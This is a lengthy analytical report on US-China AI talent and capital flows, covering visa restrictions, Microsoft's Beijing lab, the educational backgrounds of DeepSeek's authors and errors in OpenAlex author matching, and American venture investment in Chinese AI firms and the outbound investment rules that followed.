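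One weakness of this comparison is that companies that relied on H-1Bs were often technology companies, many of which were expanding in India and China in the 2000s anyway. Glennon's second test avoids this problem by using the lottery that allocates visas in years of high demand. Two similar companies may each ask for ten visas, and one gets seven while the other gets four. Because chance decided which company got fewer, any difference in their later foreign hiring should come from the lost visas. According to the Cato Institute's (2020) summary, both tests found that companies hired more people at their existing foreign offices and opened offices in new countries.

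On average, a company hired 0.4 people abroad for each visa rejection. These jobs were mostly in China, India and Canada, and most involved a lot of research and development. The response was strongest among companies that already had many foreign offices, such as Microsoft, which had laboratories in Beijing and Bangalore by 2008.

The 0.4 covers all industries and all foreign countries, so the number of AI research jobs that visa limits created in China must be much smaller. The estimate still suggests that newer restrictions, such as the large fee that Washington put on new H-1B petitions in 2025, would lead companies to move some work abroad, though since 2023 Microsoft has preferred Canada to China for that work.

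### Retreat since 2023

In June 2023 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was applying for visas to move some of its leading AI researchers from Beijing to a new laboratory in Vancouver, according to TechNode's *Microsoft to move top AI experts from China to lab in Canada* (2023). The move would affect 20 to 40 people. Rumours then spread that the whole laboratory was leaving. Pandaily's *Microsoft Research Asia Refutes Rumors of Relocating from China to Canada* (2023) reports that the laboratory denied them. Both accounts can be true, since moving 40 people would leave most of the laboratory in place.

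The following year Microsoft made a much larger offer. The South China Morning Post (2024) repeated a Wall Street Journal report that 700 to 800 people, mostly in machine learning, could transfer abroad. Microsoft said that the offer concerned a small number of employees and that anyone who declined could keep their job. According to the later Reuters investigation, Microsoft offered 1,000 engineers a move to the United States or one of three other Western countries, and only about a third accepted. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Offering Relocation Out Of China For AI, Cloud Engineers* reported that Microsoft's Asia-Pacific research and development group had about 7,000 engineers, most of them in China. On these figures, perhaps one in twenty of the group's engineers moved.

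Many senior engineers instead joined Chinese universities and technology companies, where they could do research at the same level and stay near their families. If Microsoft hoped to keep their expertise away from Chinese competitors, the offer may have backfired by making people who had been content to stay think about their next job, though Reuters doesn't report how many of those who declined later left. Before the political pressure grew, Microsoft had cut its yearly staff losses in China from about 17% in the mid-2010s to under 10%.

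Microsoft also considered closing the Beijing laboratory but decided against it. American export controls now limit its Chinese engineers' access to advanced chips and AI models, and the company does no quantum computing research in China. Since Washington began restricting AI exports, the laboratory has added branches in Vancouver, Tokyo and Singapore. The Singapore branch has run for a year, according to Microsoft Research's *Singapore lab builds connections, drives frontier research in year one* (2026).

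The rest of Microsoft's Chinese business is shrinking faster than its research. *Microsoft cuts hundreds of Azure cloud jobs in China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut between 200 and 400 cloud jobs in Beijing and Shanghai in June 2026, its third round of Chinese cuts in two years. *Microsoft cuts hundreds of mainland cloud jobs* (Feng, 2026) connects the cuts to both governments' restrictions on moving data across the border. IBM went further. It closed its Beijing research laboratory in 2021, then cut more than 1,000 jobs in August 2024 when it shut its remaining Chinese research and development operation.

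Chinese companies have cut back in the United States too, although they seldom publish how many people they employ there. In 2020 NIO had about 40 self-driving engineers in the United States and 160 in China, and had been shrinking the American team for some time, according to TechNode's *Nio names new head of self driving unit* (2020). Ren, newly hired from Momenta, was to help rebuild the self-driving work in China. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the clearest recent exception. In 2025 its AI model division, Seed, was still advertising research jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area and Seattle.

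## What researchers who crossed went on to build

Chinese-born researchers have helped build some of the best-known AI systems in the United States, and several who went home now run Chinese competitors. Individual careers show what each country gained, but it is easy to pick the ones that suit an argument. The Chinese company DeepSeek allows a fairer test because it lists the people who worked on its models, whether or not they went abroad.

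### Chinese-born researchers at American companies

In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg named 11 researchers joining Meta's new superintelligence laboratory. All 11 were immigrants who had studied in other countries, and seven were born in China (Metz and Tan, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*).

Three of the seven show the usual route. Shengjia Zhao went from Tsinghua to a doctorate at Stanford, worked on ChatGPT and GPT-4 at OpenAI, and became chief scientist of the Meta laboratory a month after the announcement. Jiahui Yu earned his bachelor's degree at the University of Science and Technology of China and his doctorate at the University of Illinois, then worked on Google's Gemini models and several of OpenAI's. Huiwen Chang went from Tsinghua to Princeton, developed image generators at Google, and then helped build GPT-4o's image generator at OpenAI. Meta was recruiting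 people who already lived in the United States and had entered American universities years earlier.

Eleven people chosen by one executive are not a representative sample. On the much longer list of GPT-5 contributors, 15% had a Chinese degree, which suggests the share is smaller elsewhere. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because someone born in China who studied only in America counts only toward the first. When OpenAI presented its Images 2.0 model in April 2026, social media users remarked that at least half of the young Asian researchers around its chief executive, Sam Altman, were ethnically Chinese, 凤凰网 reported. They were guessing from a video, and ethnicity doesn't show where someone grew up or studied.

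Whether American companies would have built the same systems without these researchers depends on how good their replacements would have been. The best clue is how much companies will pay to hire such people. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A company doesn't offer that much for people it can easily replace, although a bidding war can also push pay well above what a researcher is worth to the company. Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the study of 100 researchers, told Metz and Tan that the American AI industry is the biggest beneficiary of Chinese talent. Helen Toner of CSET described a possible wider crackdown on that talent as a real threat to American companies' lead.

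Security is the main argument on the other side. Metz and Tan write that fears of Chinese nationals passing secrets to Beijing are "not unfounded", but their example is a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023 and stole details of its designs. Screening employees by nationality would do little against someone who breaks in. Suspicion can also drive researchers away. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher at Anthropic, left for Google in 2025 partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat. Only Anthropic lost him, since he stayed in the United States.

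Some of the gains went to universities and startups. Fei-Fei Li led the creation of ImageNet, a collection of photographs, and later co-founded World Labs, which the chipmaker AMD recently bought for $8.2 billion, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). Microsoft's Beijing team used ImageNet to show that its residual networks worked. The team's paper on them is the most cited of this century by Nature's count, and Kaiming He, who co-wrote it, has worked in the United States since 2016.

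### Founders with different paths

Yang Zhilin studied at Tsinghua, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and founded Moonshot AI in Beijing in 2023.

His doctoral work dealt with the short memory of language models. At the time, models typically learned from text cut into fixed-length segments, and nothing computed for one segment carried over to the next. Transformer-XL, which Yang published in 2019 with co-authors at Carnegie Mellon and Google, stores the internal results from the previous segment and uses them to process the next. Each layer of the network can use information from one segment further back than the layer below, so a deep network can draw on text from many segments earlier.

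Moonshot released its first product, the chatbot Kimi, in October 2023 and advertised that it could take in about 200,000 Chinese characters at once. Its founder, Yang, had worked on the problem of handling long texts during his doctorate in Pittsburgh. Kimi may not use the method from his doctorate, and any company could have seen that chatbots' weakness with long documents was worth fixing.

Moonshot's models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. By July 2026 its Kimi K3 was prominent enough that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published Chan's *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, an explainer on what the model meant for Washington and Silicon Valley. Nobody can say how much of Moonshot's success comes from Yang's time in the United States. Its models also depend on its other staff, its computing power and a great deal of published research.

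Kai-Fu Lee, the founding director of Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, was born in Taiwan and moved to the United States as a child. He studied at Columbia and earned a doctorate in speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon in 1988. He founded 01.AI in Beijing in 2023, the same year Yang founded his company. Lee had far more American education and management experience than Yang, but within two years 01.AI gave up training the largest models and turned to business software, partly built on DeepSeek's models. Talent counts based on first degree would class Lee as American-origin, not as a returnee.

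Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek in 2023, never left China to study. According to Bloomberg, he is a teachers' son from a village in Guangdong and earned both his degrees at Zhejiang University. After graduating, he rented a cheap flat in Chengdu and tried to apply AI to one industry after another until he succeeded in finance, according to 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). High-Flyer, the hedge fund he built, paid for DeepSeek and supplied it with 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

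These founders were chosen for their variety, so their careers can't show which path works best. They do show that an American doctorate is neither necessary nor sufficient for founding a leading Chinese AI company. A founder's education may matter less than that of the few hundred people who do the work, and for DeepSeek there is a record of who those people are.

### DeepSeek's staff

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests. Specialists had noticed it in May 2024 because its V2 model introduced a form of attention, the mechanism a language model uses to look back at earlier text, that needs less memory. To avoid repeating calculations, a model stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. This store grows with the length of the text and takes up scarce memory on the chip. DeepSeek's method, multi-head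 latent attention, keeps one much shorter list per token and works out what it needs from that. By DeepSeek's figures, V2 needed 93.3% less of this memory than the company's previous model and cost 42.5% less to train.

In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said that nobody on the V2 team had returned from overseas. Most were fresh graduates of leading Chinese universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, or people a few years out of university. He said that V2's new form of attention began with one young researcher's idea, and that a team spent months making it work. He conceded that the best people in the field might be working abroad, but he hoped that DeepSeek could develop such researchers itself.

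Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, checked this story against publication records. They looked up each name on DeepSeek's five main papers from January 2024 to February 2025 in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers. OpenAlex lists the institutions that authors gave on each paper, so a person's papers in date order show a rough career history. Zegart and Johnston's June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution added two newer papers, on V3.2 and V4.

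| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Five or more years in the United States | 9 | 13 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

Accounts of the 2025 study differ on what share of DeepSeek authors had ever been affiliated with a Chinese institution. The paper gives 98%, while *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), a policy brief by the same researchers, gives 89%. Both percentages describe the same 197 people, and Asia Business Daily's *Hoover Institution at Stanford Analyzes 201 Researchers* gives that number alongside the lower percentage. The 197 are 98% of the 201 authors with known affiliations and 89% of the 222 authors in one of the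 paper's charts. The 98% figure is correct, because nobody knows where the others had worked. The figure matters little, since everyone on DeepSeek's staff has by definition worked for a Chinese institution.

Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now produce leading AI researchers by itself, but also that American universities helped develop researchers who then strengthened China. Their summary, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, calls American training a "launchpad" and says that nearly 70% of the DeepSeek authors with American ties now work in China.

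The United States trained few of these researchers, which weakens the interpretation of it as an incubator. Of the 49 authors with an American affiliation in the 2025 data, 31 had it for a single year. That is too short for a doctorate and more likely means an exchange, a visit or one paper written with an American group. Nine had stayed for five years or more, under 5% of all authors with known affiliations. The proportion was about the same in the 2026 update, at 13 of 271.

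The 80 authors with American ties in the 2026 update are also the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. If they did the most important work, even a small number of them could have made a large difference. But older researchers have had more time to collect citations and to go abroad, so authors with American ties would tend to have more citations even if American training added nothing. The 2026 counts also reflect DeepSeek's own success. The median citation count for all authors almost tripled in about a year, and Johnston and Zegart attribute part of the rise to how quickly other researchers took up the company's 2025 papers.

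Many of these authors aren't researchers. DeepSeek's V3 paper sorts its contributors by job, and about a quarter worked in data annotation, business or compliance. Data annotators label and check the examples a model learns from. Everyone in that quarter counts as much in the percentages as an engineer who designed the model.

### Researchers with the same name

The larger problem is that OpenAlex may not have found the right people. Its software uses clues such as co-authors and subject to decide which papers belong to the same author. This is hard for Chinese names, because writing them in the Latin alphabet drops the characters and tones that tell people apart. The Yao Shunyu who left Anthropic for Google shares his romanised name with another Tsinghua graduate, who left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent in 2025. In Chinese, their given names differ by one character. If OpenAlex merged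 their records, it would show one man who had both stayed in the United States and returned to China.

Author databases sometimes merge the records of different people. In *Significant errors in author information* (Augustyn, 2026), an OpenAlex user reports that one paper's second author, Miaosen Pang, appears in OpenAlex's bulk data as "Marion Pang", and that the author's profile seems to include a biomedical researcher's work.

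The 2025 study seems to have combined the careers of different people in several cases. Zegart and Johnston list Liang Wenfeng among people who moved back and forth between China and the United States several times, which fits no published account of his life. The study also lists Zhenda Xie, who worked on all five papers, as having spent eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica, a scientific society for optics. Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek and AI Innovation*, found that Xie had studied entirely in China and had been an intern at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, so the optics career probably belongs to someone else.

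The incubator reading depends most on nine long stayers, and Xie is one of them. Another is Minghua Zhang, with more than a decade at Stony Brook University in New York, where a professor of atmospheric science has the same name. A third appears only as "B. Zhang", and Zhang is one of the most common surnames in China. The study names only these three of the nine, and all three are doubtful.

The current jobs look just as odd. Of the 201 authors, 30 were recorded as working outside China in 2025, within weeks or months of appearing on DeepSeek papers. Fifteen were listed in the United States, at places that included Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Otsuka and the healthcare provider Health First. Others were listed in Panama, Poland and Ireland. Four authors were recorded as never having studied or worked in China. A few authors may be former interns who went abroad for a doctorate,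 or outside collaborators. But two of those recorded as having settled in the United States, Peiyi Wang and Bingxuan Wang, are among the 31 people who contributed to all five papers, so their records are probably wrong.

If all 30 were people who had never left China, the share with purely Chinese careers would be 70% instead of 55%. That is the most this error could change the figure, and other errors could make the 55% too high. A catalogue can split one person's papers between two profiles, hiding a real stay in America, or match a returnee's name to a Chinese namesake who never went abroad. Merged profiles are still the bigger problem for this study, because a merger can add a foreign institution to a career but can't remove one.

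Mergers would also make authors with American ties look distinguished, since a merged profile combines two people's papers and citations. This may help explain why DeepSeek's authors had an average of 61 publications each and a median of 24, a great many for fresh graduates and doctoral students. Zegart and Johnston use this finding to dispute Liang's description of a young team. Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* also describes a team of recent graduates and current students.

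They also argue that many of DeepSeek's central contributors were better established than OpenAI's researchers. The 31 who worked on every paper had a median of 501 citations, against 338 for the 265 people credited on a document about OpenAI's o1. This compares DeepSeek's most committed staff with everyone on OpenAI's list, and the median for DeepSeek's full list was 249.

Differences between the two editions are another sign that the data are unstable. In both, the core team that worked on every paper had 31 members. Anyone who contributed to all seven papers also contributed to the first five, so these should be the same 31 people. In 2025, 14 of them had only Chinese affiliations, compared with ten in 2026. Either at least four of them gained a foreign affiliation within about a year, or OpenAlex had changed their profiles. The core team's median citation count for 2025 is 501 in the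 original edition and roughly 700 in the update.

The 2026 figures also leave out 85 authors with no known affiliation, almost a quarter of the total. The home-grown share would be 65% if all of them had spent their careers in China and 41% if none had. In the 2025 data, authors with no recorded institution had published very little, which suggests they were junior. Junior staff are more likely to have come straight from a Chinese university, so the true share is probably above 53.5%.

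### Degrees and teachers

Allen avoided the matching problem by searching for people one at a time. He looked for personal websites, LinkedIn pages and other profiles of the 31 DeepSeek staff who were named as core contributors in the company's papers or marked as having left. He found educational histories for 22 of them.

All 18 first degrees Allen found came from Chinese universities, as did 21 of the 23 graduate degrees, counting one from Hong Kong. The exceptions were Xingchao Liu, who has a doctorate from the University of Texas at Austin, and Zizheng Pan, who has one from Monash University in Australia and was an intern at Nvidia. Both worked on a model that handles images as well as text, released in December 2024, so their foreign degrees don't contradict what Liang had said about the V2 team five months earlier. Of the core contributors to R1 whose education Allen could find, all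 but one had studied only in China, and that one had been a visiting student at Stanford.

His sample is small, and he could find nothing on nine of the 31. People who publish their CVs may differ from those who don't, though most people would want to advertise a foreign doctorate. He also counted degrees, while OpenAlex records any affiliation, so a year as a visiting student counts only in the OpenAlex study, which explains some of the gap between the two. Degrees found by hand are better evidence of how much American training mattered, and they favour the view that the talent was home-grown.

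Some of the staff might have found it hard to study in the United States. Five of the 18 first degrees came from Beihang University, Harbin Institute of Technology and Northwestern Polytechnical University. Since 2020, American rules have made it difficult for graduates of these universities to get student visas because of the universities' ties to the Chinese military. Allen doesn't give graduation dates, so it isn't clear how many of the five the rules would have affected.

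Contrary to his expectation, Allen found little evidence that American training had also reached DeepSeek indirectly, through professors who had studied in the United States and then taught in China. Of the 13 graduate advisers he identified, eight had been educated entirely in China. Only three had American doctorates. Two of them teach at American universities, and the third is Baining Guo of Microsoft's Beijing laboratory.

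That laboratory is the strongest American link in the data. Four of the 13 advisers worked there, Xie was an intern there, and Daya Guo, a core contributor to R1, was a joint doctoral student between the laboratory and Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou. Zegart and Johnston's data list Daya Guo at Microsoft Research in Britain, probably because OpenAlex assigned the company's name to the wrong office. Studies can therefore differ on whether someone who learned from an American company in Beijing went abroad or trained entirely in China.

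We can't tell from affiliations what researchers learned or how much it mattered to the finished model. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens without ever having to return to an earlier saved copy because of a loss spike. The model's design and good luck may have helped, but a team with few American-trained members evidently knew how to run large training jobs, which is the kind of tacit knowledge that hiring from abroad might supply.

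Much of what the team built on still came from abroad. Liang told ChinaTalk's interviewer that generations of researchers in Western-led technical communities had created the scaling laws, and that Chinese companies had mostly waited for such advances to arrive. He estimated in 2024 that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones for the same result, and he attributed the gap equally to weaker model designs and training methods and to less efficient use of data. He thought that technology had no real secrets but took time and money to copy, and that the know-how his staff built up was DeepSeek's main protection against competitors.

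## American venture capital in Chinese AI companies

A hedge fund paid for DeepSeek's computers, but most Chinese AI startups had to raise money from outside investors, some of them American. Sequoia Capital China, the Chinese arm of a Californian venture firm, invested $30 million in Moonshot AI, starting in March 2023. Other American firms backed SenseTime, Megvii and ByteDance. The American investors also provided contacts and advice, whose value is harder to estimate.

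### From an American endowment to a Beijing startup

The money usually comes from American limited partners, such as university endowments, which commit dollars to a fund. A team based in China chooses which companies to invest in. Sequoia set up its Chinese arm with local partners in 2005, and GGV Capital, another Californian firm, opened its first Chinese office the same year. By 2014 about half of GGV's partners reportedly worked in China, according to *The CCP's Investors* (2024), the House Select Committee on the CCP's report on its investigation of five American firms.

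An American fund usually buys shares in a holding company that the founders set up, typically in the Cayman Islands, rather than in the Chinese company itself. The holding company owns a subsidiary in China. Chinese law limits foreign ownership in some industries, including many internet services. In those industries, the subsidiary signs contracts with an operating company that the founders own. The contracts pass on the profits and give the holding company control. Lawyers call this a variable interest entity. Its weakness is that the foreign investor relies on the founders to honour the contracts and on Chinese courts to enforce them.

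The offshore company makes it easier for investors to take their money out in dollars. China restricts the exchange of its currency, but investors can list the Cayman company's shares in New York or Hong Kong, or sell the whole company to a foreign buyer. Malkin (2021), in *China's Experience in Building a Venture Capital Sector*, calls listing abroad the most reliable way to earn dollar returns. The three largest American exchanges had 252 Chinese companies listed in January 2023, according to Luong (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. Investors can have trouble selling their stakes if a listing falls through. In February 2019 GGV began investing in Megvii, which had hired two of the inventors of residual networks. GGV later tried to sell its stake of more than $15 million and found few buyers.

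Many of these firms also ran renminbi funds, which raise Chinese currency, mostly from Chinese investors, and can buy into industries closed to foreigners. The same partners often worked for both kinds of fund. Any estimate of "American investment" therefore depends on whether it counts Chinese money invested by an American firm, or an American university's money invested by a team in Beijing.

### CSET's count of the deals

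In February 2023 Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of CSET published a count of American investments in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, based on Crunchbase, a commercial database of startup funding. They found that 167 American investors took part in 401 deals, 17% of the 2,299 in the data. Those deals raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies, 37% of the $110 billion that all Chinese AI companies raised. About 91% of the deals came at venture stages, such as the angel and seed rounds in which a startup raises its first money.

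Taipei Times (2023) reported that GGV took part in 43 of the deals, Qualcomm Ventures in 13 and Intel Capital in 11. Qualcomm's count may have changed, because CSET updated the study two weeks later with information from the company.

The $40.2 billion is the total size of the funding rounds that Americans joined, and CSET's researchers say they don't know how much of it the Americans paid. If a Chinese startup raises $100 million and the only American investor pays $10 million, the total includes the full $100 million.

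| Way of counting | Amount recorded as American |
|---|---|
| What the American investor paid | $10 million |
| Equal shares for each investor, as Hanemann and colleagues count | $25 million |
| The whole round, as in CSET's $40.2 billion | $100 million |

If American investors supplied a quarter of the money in the rounds they joined, they put in about $10 billion, or 9% of everything Chinese AI companies raised. If they supplied half, they put in about $20 billion, or 18%. Figures for single firms can also include other investors' money. Intel Capital has taken part in Chinese deals worth $1.4 billion since 2015, but Tom's Hardware's *Intel Capital's investments in Chinese AI startups draw US govt attention* points out that this is the total value of those deals.

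Reports often overlook this distinction. Nikkei Asia's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors* reported that Americans had "funneled" more than $40 billion into the 251 companies. *A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives $40.29 billion across 760 deals from 2015 to 2023. Under CSET's definitions, the 359 additional deals would have raised only about $90 million in total, or $250,000 each. That is hard to believe, so the larger deal count has probably been paired with the older dollar total.

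The $40.2 billion is also an upper limit only for the investors and deals in CSET's data. Crunchbase lacks some deals and some amounts. American money in a fund classified as Chinese would not count either.

People also misquote CSET's figure of 92%. It is the share of deals with only Chinese investors among those that had no American participant. Americans took part in 17% of all deals, so the 92% applies to the other 1,898, which gives about 1,750 deals, or 76% of the total. Investors in these all-Chinese deals supplied at least 71% of the $69.8 billion raised without Americans, which is about $50 billion, or 45% of all the money raised. They therefore made three-quarters of the deals but may have supplied less than half the money.

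Deals with an American participant averaged $100 million, compared with about $37 million for the rest. Most of the 401 deals came early in a company's life, but $100 million is far above the size of a normal seed round, so a few very large deals must account for most of the dollars. It is unclear whether American investors' reputations attracted the extra money or whether those investors preferred companies that were already raising a lot.

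### Advice, introductions and a well-known name

Weinstein thought American investors' endorsement mattered more than their money. She told Nikkei Asia that Chinese AI companies would find money with or without Americans, but that American backing let them say "look, Intel backed me". A young company has few customers and little revenue, so other investors look at who has already invested in it. Luong gives the example of Easy Tech, a Chinese AI chip company. Intel Capital's investment raised its profile, and a state-backed venture fund in the city of Zhuhai then invested too.

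The Select Committee collected examples of other help. GGV ran a financial training programme with Tsinghua University for companies in its network, and helped its companies with recruiting and marketing. One GGV partner described himself as "a part time therapist" to founders facing decisions such as layoffs. Walden International, a Californian firm that invests heavily in chips, told the committee that it often helped companies find staff and other investors. When the US government was investigating TikTok in 2020, Sequoia partner Doug Leone reportedly pressed officials for a solution that would keep the app running in the United States.

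American investors gave their most technical help to chip companies. Walden's founder, Lip-Bu Tan, sat on the board of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, from 2001 to 2018, and for part of that time also ran Cadence, an American company that sells chip-design software. He also advised the chip-equipment maker AMEC on strategy, hiring and customers. The committee's examples of help to AI companies involve finance, recruitment and foreign markets, and none involves teaching a startup how to train a model. American investors probably passed on much less of the tacit knowledge behind AI systems than an engineer returning to China from Google would.

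Malkin writes that foreign funds originally supplied the expertise and capital for China's venture industry, usually through Chinese investors who had worked abroad and returned. Foreign firms lost their lead once Chinese firms had the expertise and capital themselves. In 2019 CKGSB, a Chinese business school, reported that foreign funds had led most Chinese venture deals a decade earlier, but that Chinese funds now led the vast majority.

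### Companies with and without foreign investors

Chinese companies with foreign venture investors have consistently been more likely to list on foreign exchanges, according to Malkin. The Select Committee quotes research finding that they are also more likely to work with prestigious law firms, banks and accountants. Selection could explain both results. Dollar funds look for companies that can list abroad, because that is how the funds get paid, and founders who take dollars usually set up the offshore company they would need for a foreign listing.

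*Do venture capital firms benefit from international syndicates?* found that venture firms in emerging markets had more successful sales and listings of their companies after they had invested alongside foreign firms. The researchers attribute this to learning. This explanation fits the history of Chinese venture capital, but foreign firms may also have picked partners that were already improving.

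*Venture Capital Networks and Cross-Border Startup Knowledge Spillovers*, by Qiu, handles selection more carefully and finds that knowledge also flows to the United States. Qiu looked at patents that foreign startups held before their first American venture deal. After the deal, American organisations became 18% more likely to cite those patents, while citations from other countries didn't change. If American funds had simply chosen startups whose technology was becoming fashionable, citations should have risen everywhere. The increase was concentrated among American startups linked to the investor through earlier joint deals, which suggests that investors were spreading knowledge of the technology. The study covers startups from many countries, and patents capture only a small part of AI, so the 18% is not an estimate for Chinese AI companies.

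Comparing companies backed by a firm's dollar fund with companies backed by its renminbi fund would better isolate the effect of dollar funding, since the same partners often choose the companies for both. It still would not measure the value of the firm's advice, because both groups receive it. There seems to be no study of either kind limited to AI. American investors plausibly made Chinese AI companies better than they would otherwise have been, especially in the early years, but this is untested.

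### The Select Committee's case against five firms

In February 2024, the House of Representatives' Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on investments by GGV, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures, Sequoia and Walden. Using the firms' internal documents, it concluded that they had invested at least $3 billion in Chinese companies that supported China's military or human rights abuses or strengthened its chip industry. More than $1.9 billion of that had gone to AI companies. The committee also noted that these firms had backed seven members of an AI "national team" that Beijing began to form in 2017, including Megvii, SenseTime and Alibaba's cloud business.

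ByteDance accounts for $1.4 billion of the AI total, nearly three-quarters. The committee objected to ByteDance mostly over propaganda, its work with China's police and TikTok's handling of American users' data. The rest of the AI total is spread over many smaller stakes, including several in facial-recognition companies that the US government later put on trade blacklists over the surveillance of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang.

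| Company | Investor and amount | Dates of investment | Blacklisted | What happened to the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yitu | Sequoia China, about $20 million | From June 2014 | October 2019 | Sequoia China kept its dollar stake |
| DeepGlint | Sequoia China, about $15 million | From April 2014 | 2021 | Sold in 2023 |
| SenseTime | Qualcomm Ventures, $19 million | 2017 and 2018 | 2019 | Sold by November 2022 |
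| Megvii | GGV, $15–20 million | From February 2019 | October 2019 | GGV was trying to sell |
| Intellifusion | Walden, about $66 million | 2018 to February 2020 | June 2020 | No sale reported |

All five investments began before the blacklisting, which supports the investors' main reply that they had followed the policy of the time. Several described an era of optimism lasting about 15 years, and Sequoia said American officials were encouraging business in China when it arrived there. GGV said that when it invested in Megvii, American banks were preparing the company's share listing, and it pointed to a prospectus that described the technology as meant for civilian use. Qualcomm Ventures said it had since begun checking whether a company's customers include the military.

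The documents weaken this defence. GGV's November 2018 memo on Megvii repeatedly mentioned police customers favourably and did not list misuse as a risk. Walden's memo on Intellifusion counted the company's expansion into Xinjiang as an advantage. The investors may not have known how the police would use the systems, but they knew the police were buying them. Walden also invested $35 million in the chip company SJSemi about a year after Washington blacklisted it.

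The committee's totals need more caution than its documents. They include money from renminbi funds, and Sequoia told the committee that its Chinese arm's renminbi funds had no American limited partners. Sequoia China put $81 million into 4Paradigm, an AI company that sold decision-making software to the Chinese military, and about $76 million of that was in renminbi. More than half of the $138 million that the committee counted for AI companies blacklisted over human rights was also in renminbi. The committee included these sums because the renminbi funds shared partners, contacts and a brand with the dollar funds. That is a good reason to count them when measuring how much American firms helped Chinese companies, but it doesn't make the money American. The totals also leave out some investment, since the committee examined only five firms and didn't count most of the more than $700 million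 that one of the smaller ones had invested in Chinese chips and AI.

### Whether Chinese money would have filled the gap

In its *Summary of Select Committee Investigation Findings* (2024), the House Select Committee on the CCP asked whether China could have built world-class AI and chip industries without these investments, and implied that China could not have. Weinstein thinks the companies would have found the money anyway, which implies that China could have, at least for AI.

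CSET's figures support Weinstein, since Chinese investors made three-quarters of the deals without foreign help. There is also evidence that the Chinese state steps in when private investors retreat. *Coming to the Rescue*, a study of the US-China trade war, found that independent venture funds invested less in the industries most exposed to it, while government funds kept investing at the same rate. Startups in areas with more government venture money also produced more patents in response to the trade war. Patents are an imperfect measure here, because a startup competing for state money has a reason to file more of them.

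Chinese government money is an imperfect substitute for American venture capital. Luong describes Chinese state investment funds as prone to corruption and waste, and reports that some regions set up AI funds although they had few AI companies. The amount these funds raised fell by 35% in 2022. State investors are also less able than American ones to introduce a startup to customers in California.

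Timing probably settles much of the disagreement. In the early 2000s, when Walden backed SMIC, China had little venture capital of its own, so an American investor could make a real difference. By 2019 a promising AI startup in Beijing had many Chinese investors to choose from. American money in the 2015–2021 boom most likely made funding rounds larger and companies better known, but few companies would have failed without it.

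### How the channel narrowed

American venture investment in China fell sharply from its 2018 peak before Washington had any rule against it. In June 2023 Sequoia announced that it would separate from its Chinese arm, which took the name HongShan. The two had shared profits, contacts and some office functions. GGV announced a similar split in September, two months after a House committee began investigating it.

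These separations were more certain to cut off American advice than American money. American investors were still the largest source of capital for Sequoia's Chinese arm in 2023, and the committee noted that the split did not stop them from investing in HongShan. Working in China had also become harder. One firm told the committee that its Chinese staff were "scared to death" of handing over basic information about its funds, and another said that Beijing was pressing venture firms not to cooperate. GSR said that Chinese data rules prevented it from disclosing what it had invested in certain companies.

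President Biden ordered the first American limits on outbound investment in August 2023, and the Treasury's rules took effect in January 2025. For AI, they ban Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop systems for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or that train a model with more than 10^25 calculations (10^24 if the model is trained mainly on biological data). Americans who invest in a Chinese company that trains a model with more than 10^23 calculations must notify the Treasury.

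Training DeepSeek's V3 took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 calculations, a third of the limit. This uses the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, counting the roughly 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters that are used for each token, over 14.8 trillion training tokens. An American fund could legally have backed another Chinese company to train a similar model, as long as the fund notified the Treasury and the company didn't intend the model for a banned use.

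An early draft of the military ban covered only AI designed "exclusively" for military uses. Luong objected that most AI systems are general-purpose, and that 4Paradigm sold to the army without being a military company. The final rules also cover systems that the developer intends for military uses. She recommended a list of banned companies, so that two investors assessing the same startup would not reach different conclusions. She also warned that American limits would work poorly without allies, because investors from other countries fund Chinese AI too.

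The rules also cover American institutions that invest through other firms' funds. An endowment, for example, that puts more than $2 million into a foreign fund likely to back Chinese AI companies needs a contractual promise that its money won't go into restricted deals. This closes part of the gap left by the HongShan split.

In December 2025 Congress put the programme into law with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act). The Act extends the limits to Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and adds supercomputing and hypersonic weapons to the technologies covered. On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed regulations to carry out the Act, which would also cover biotechnology, according to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026).

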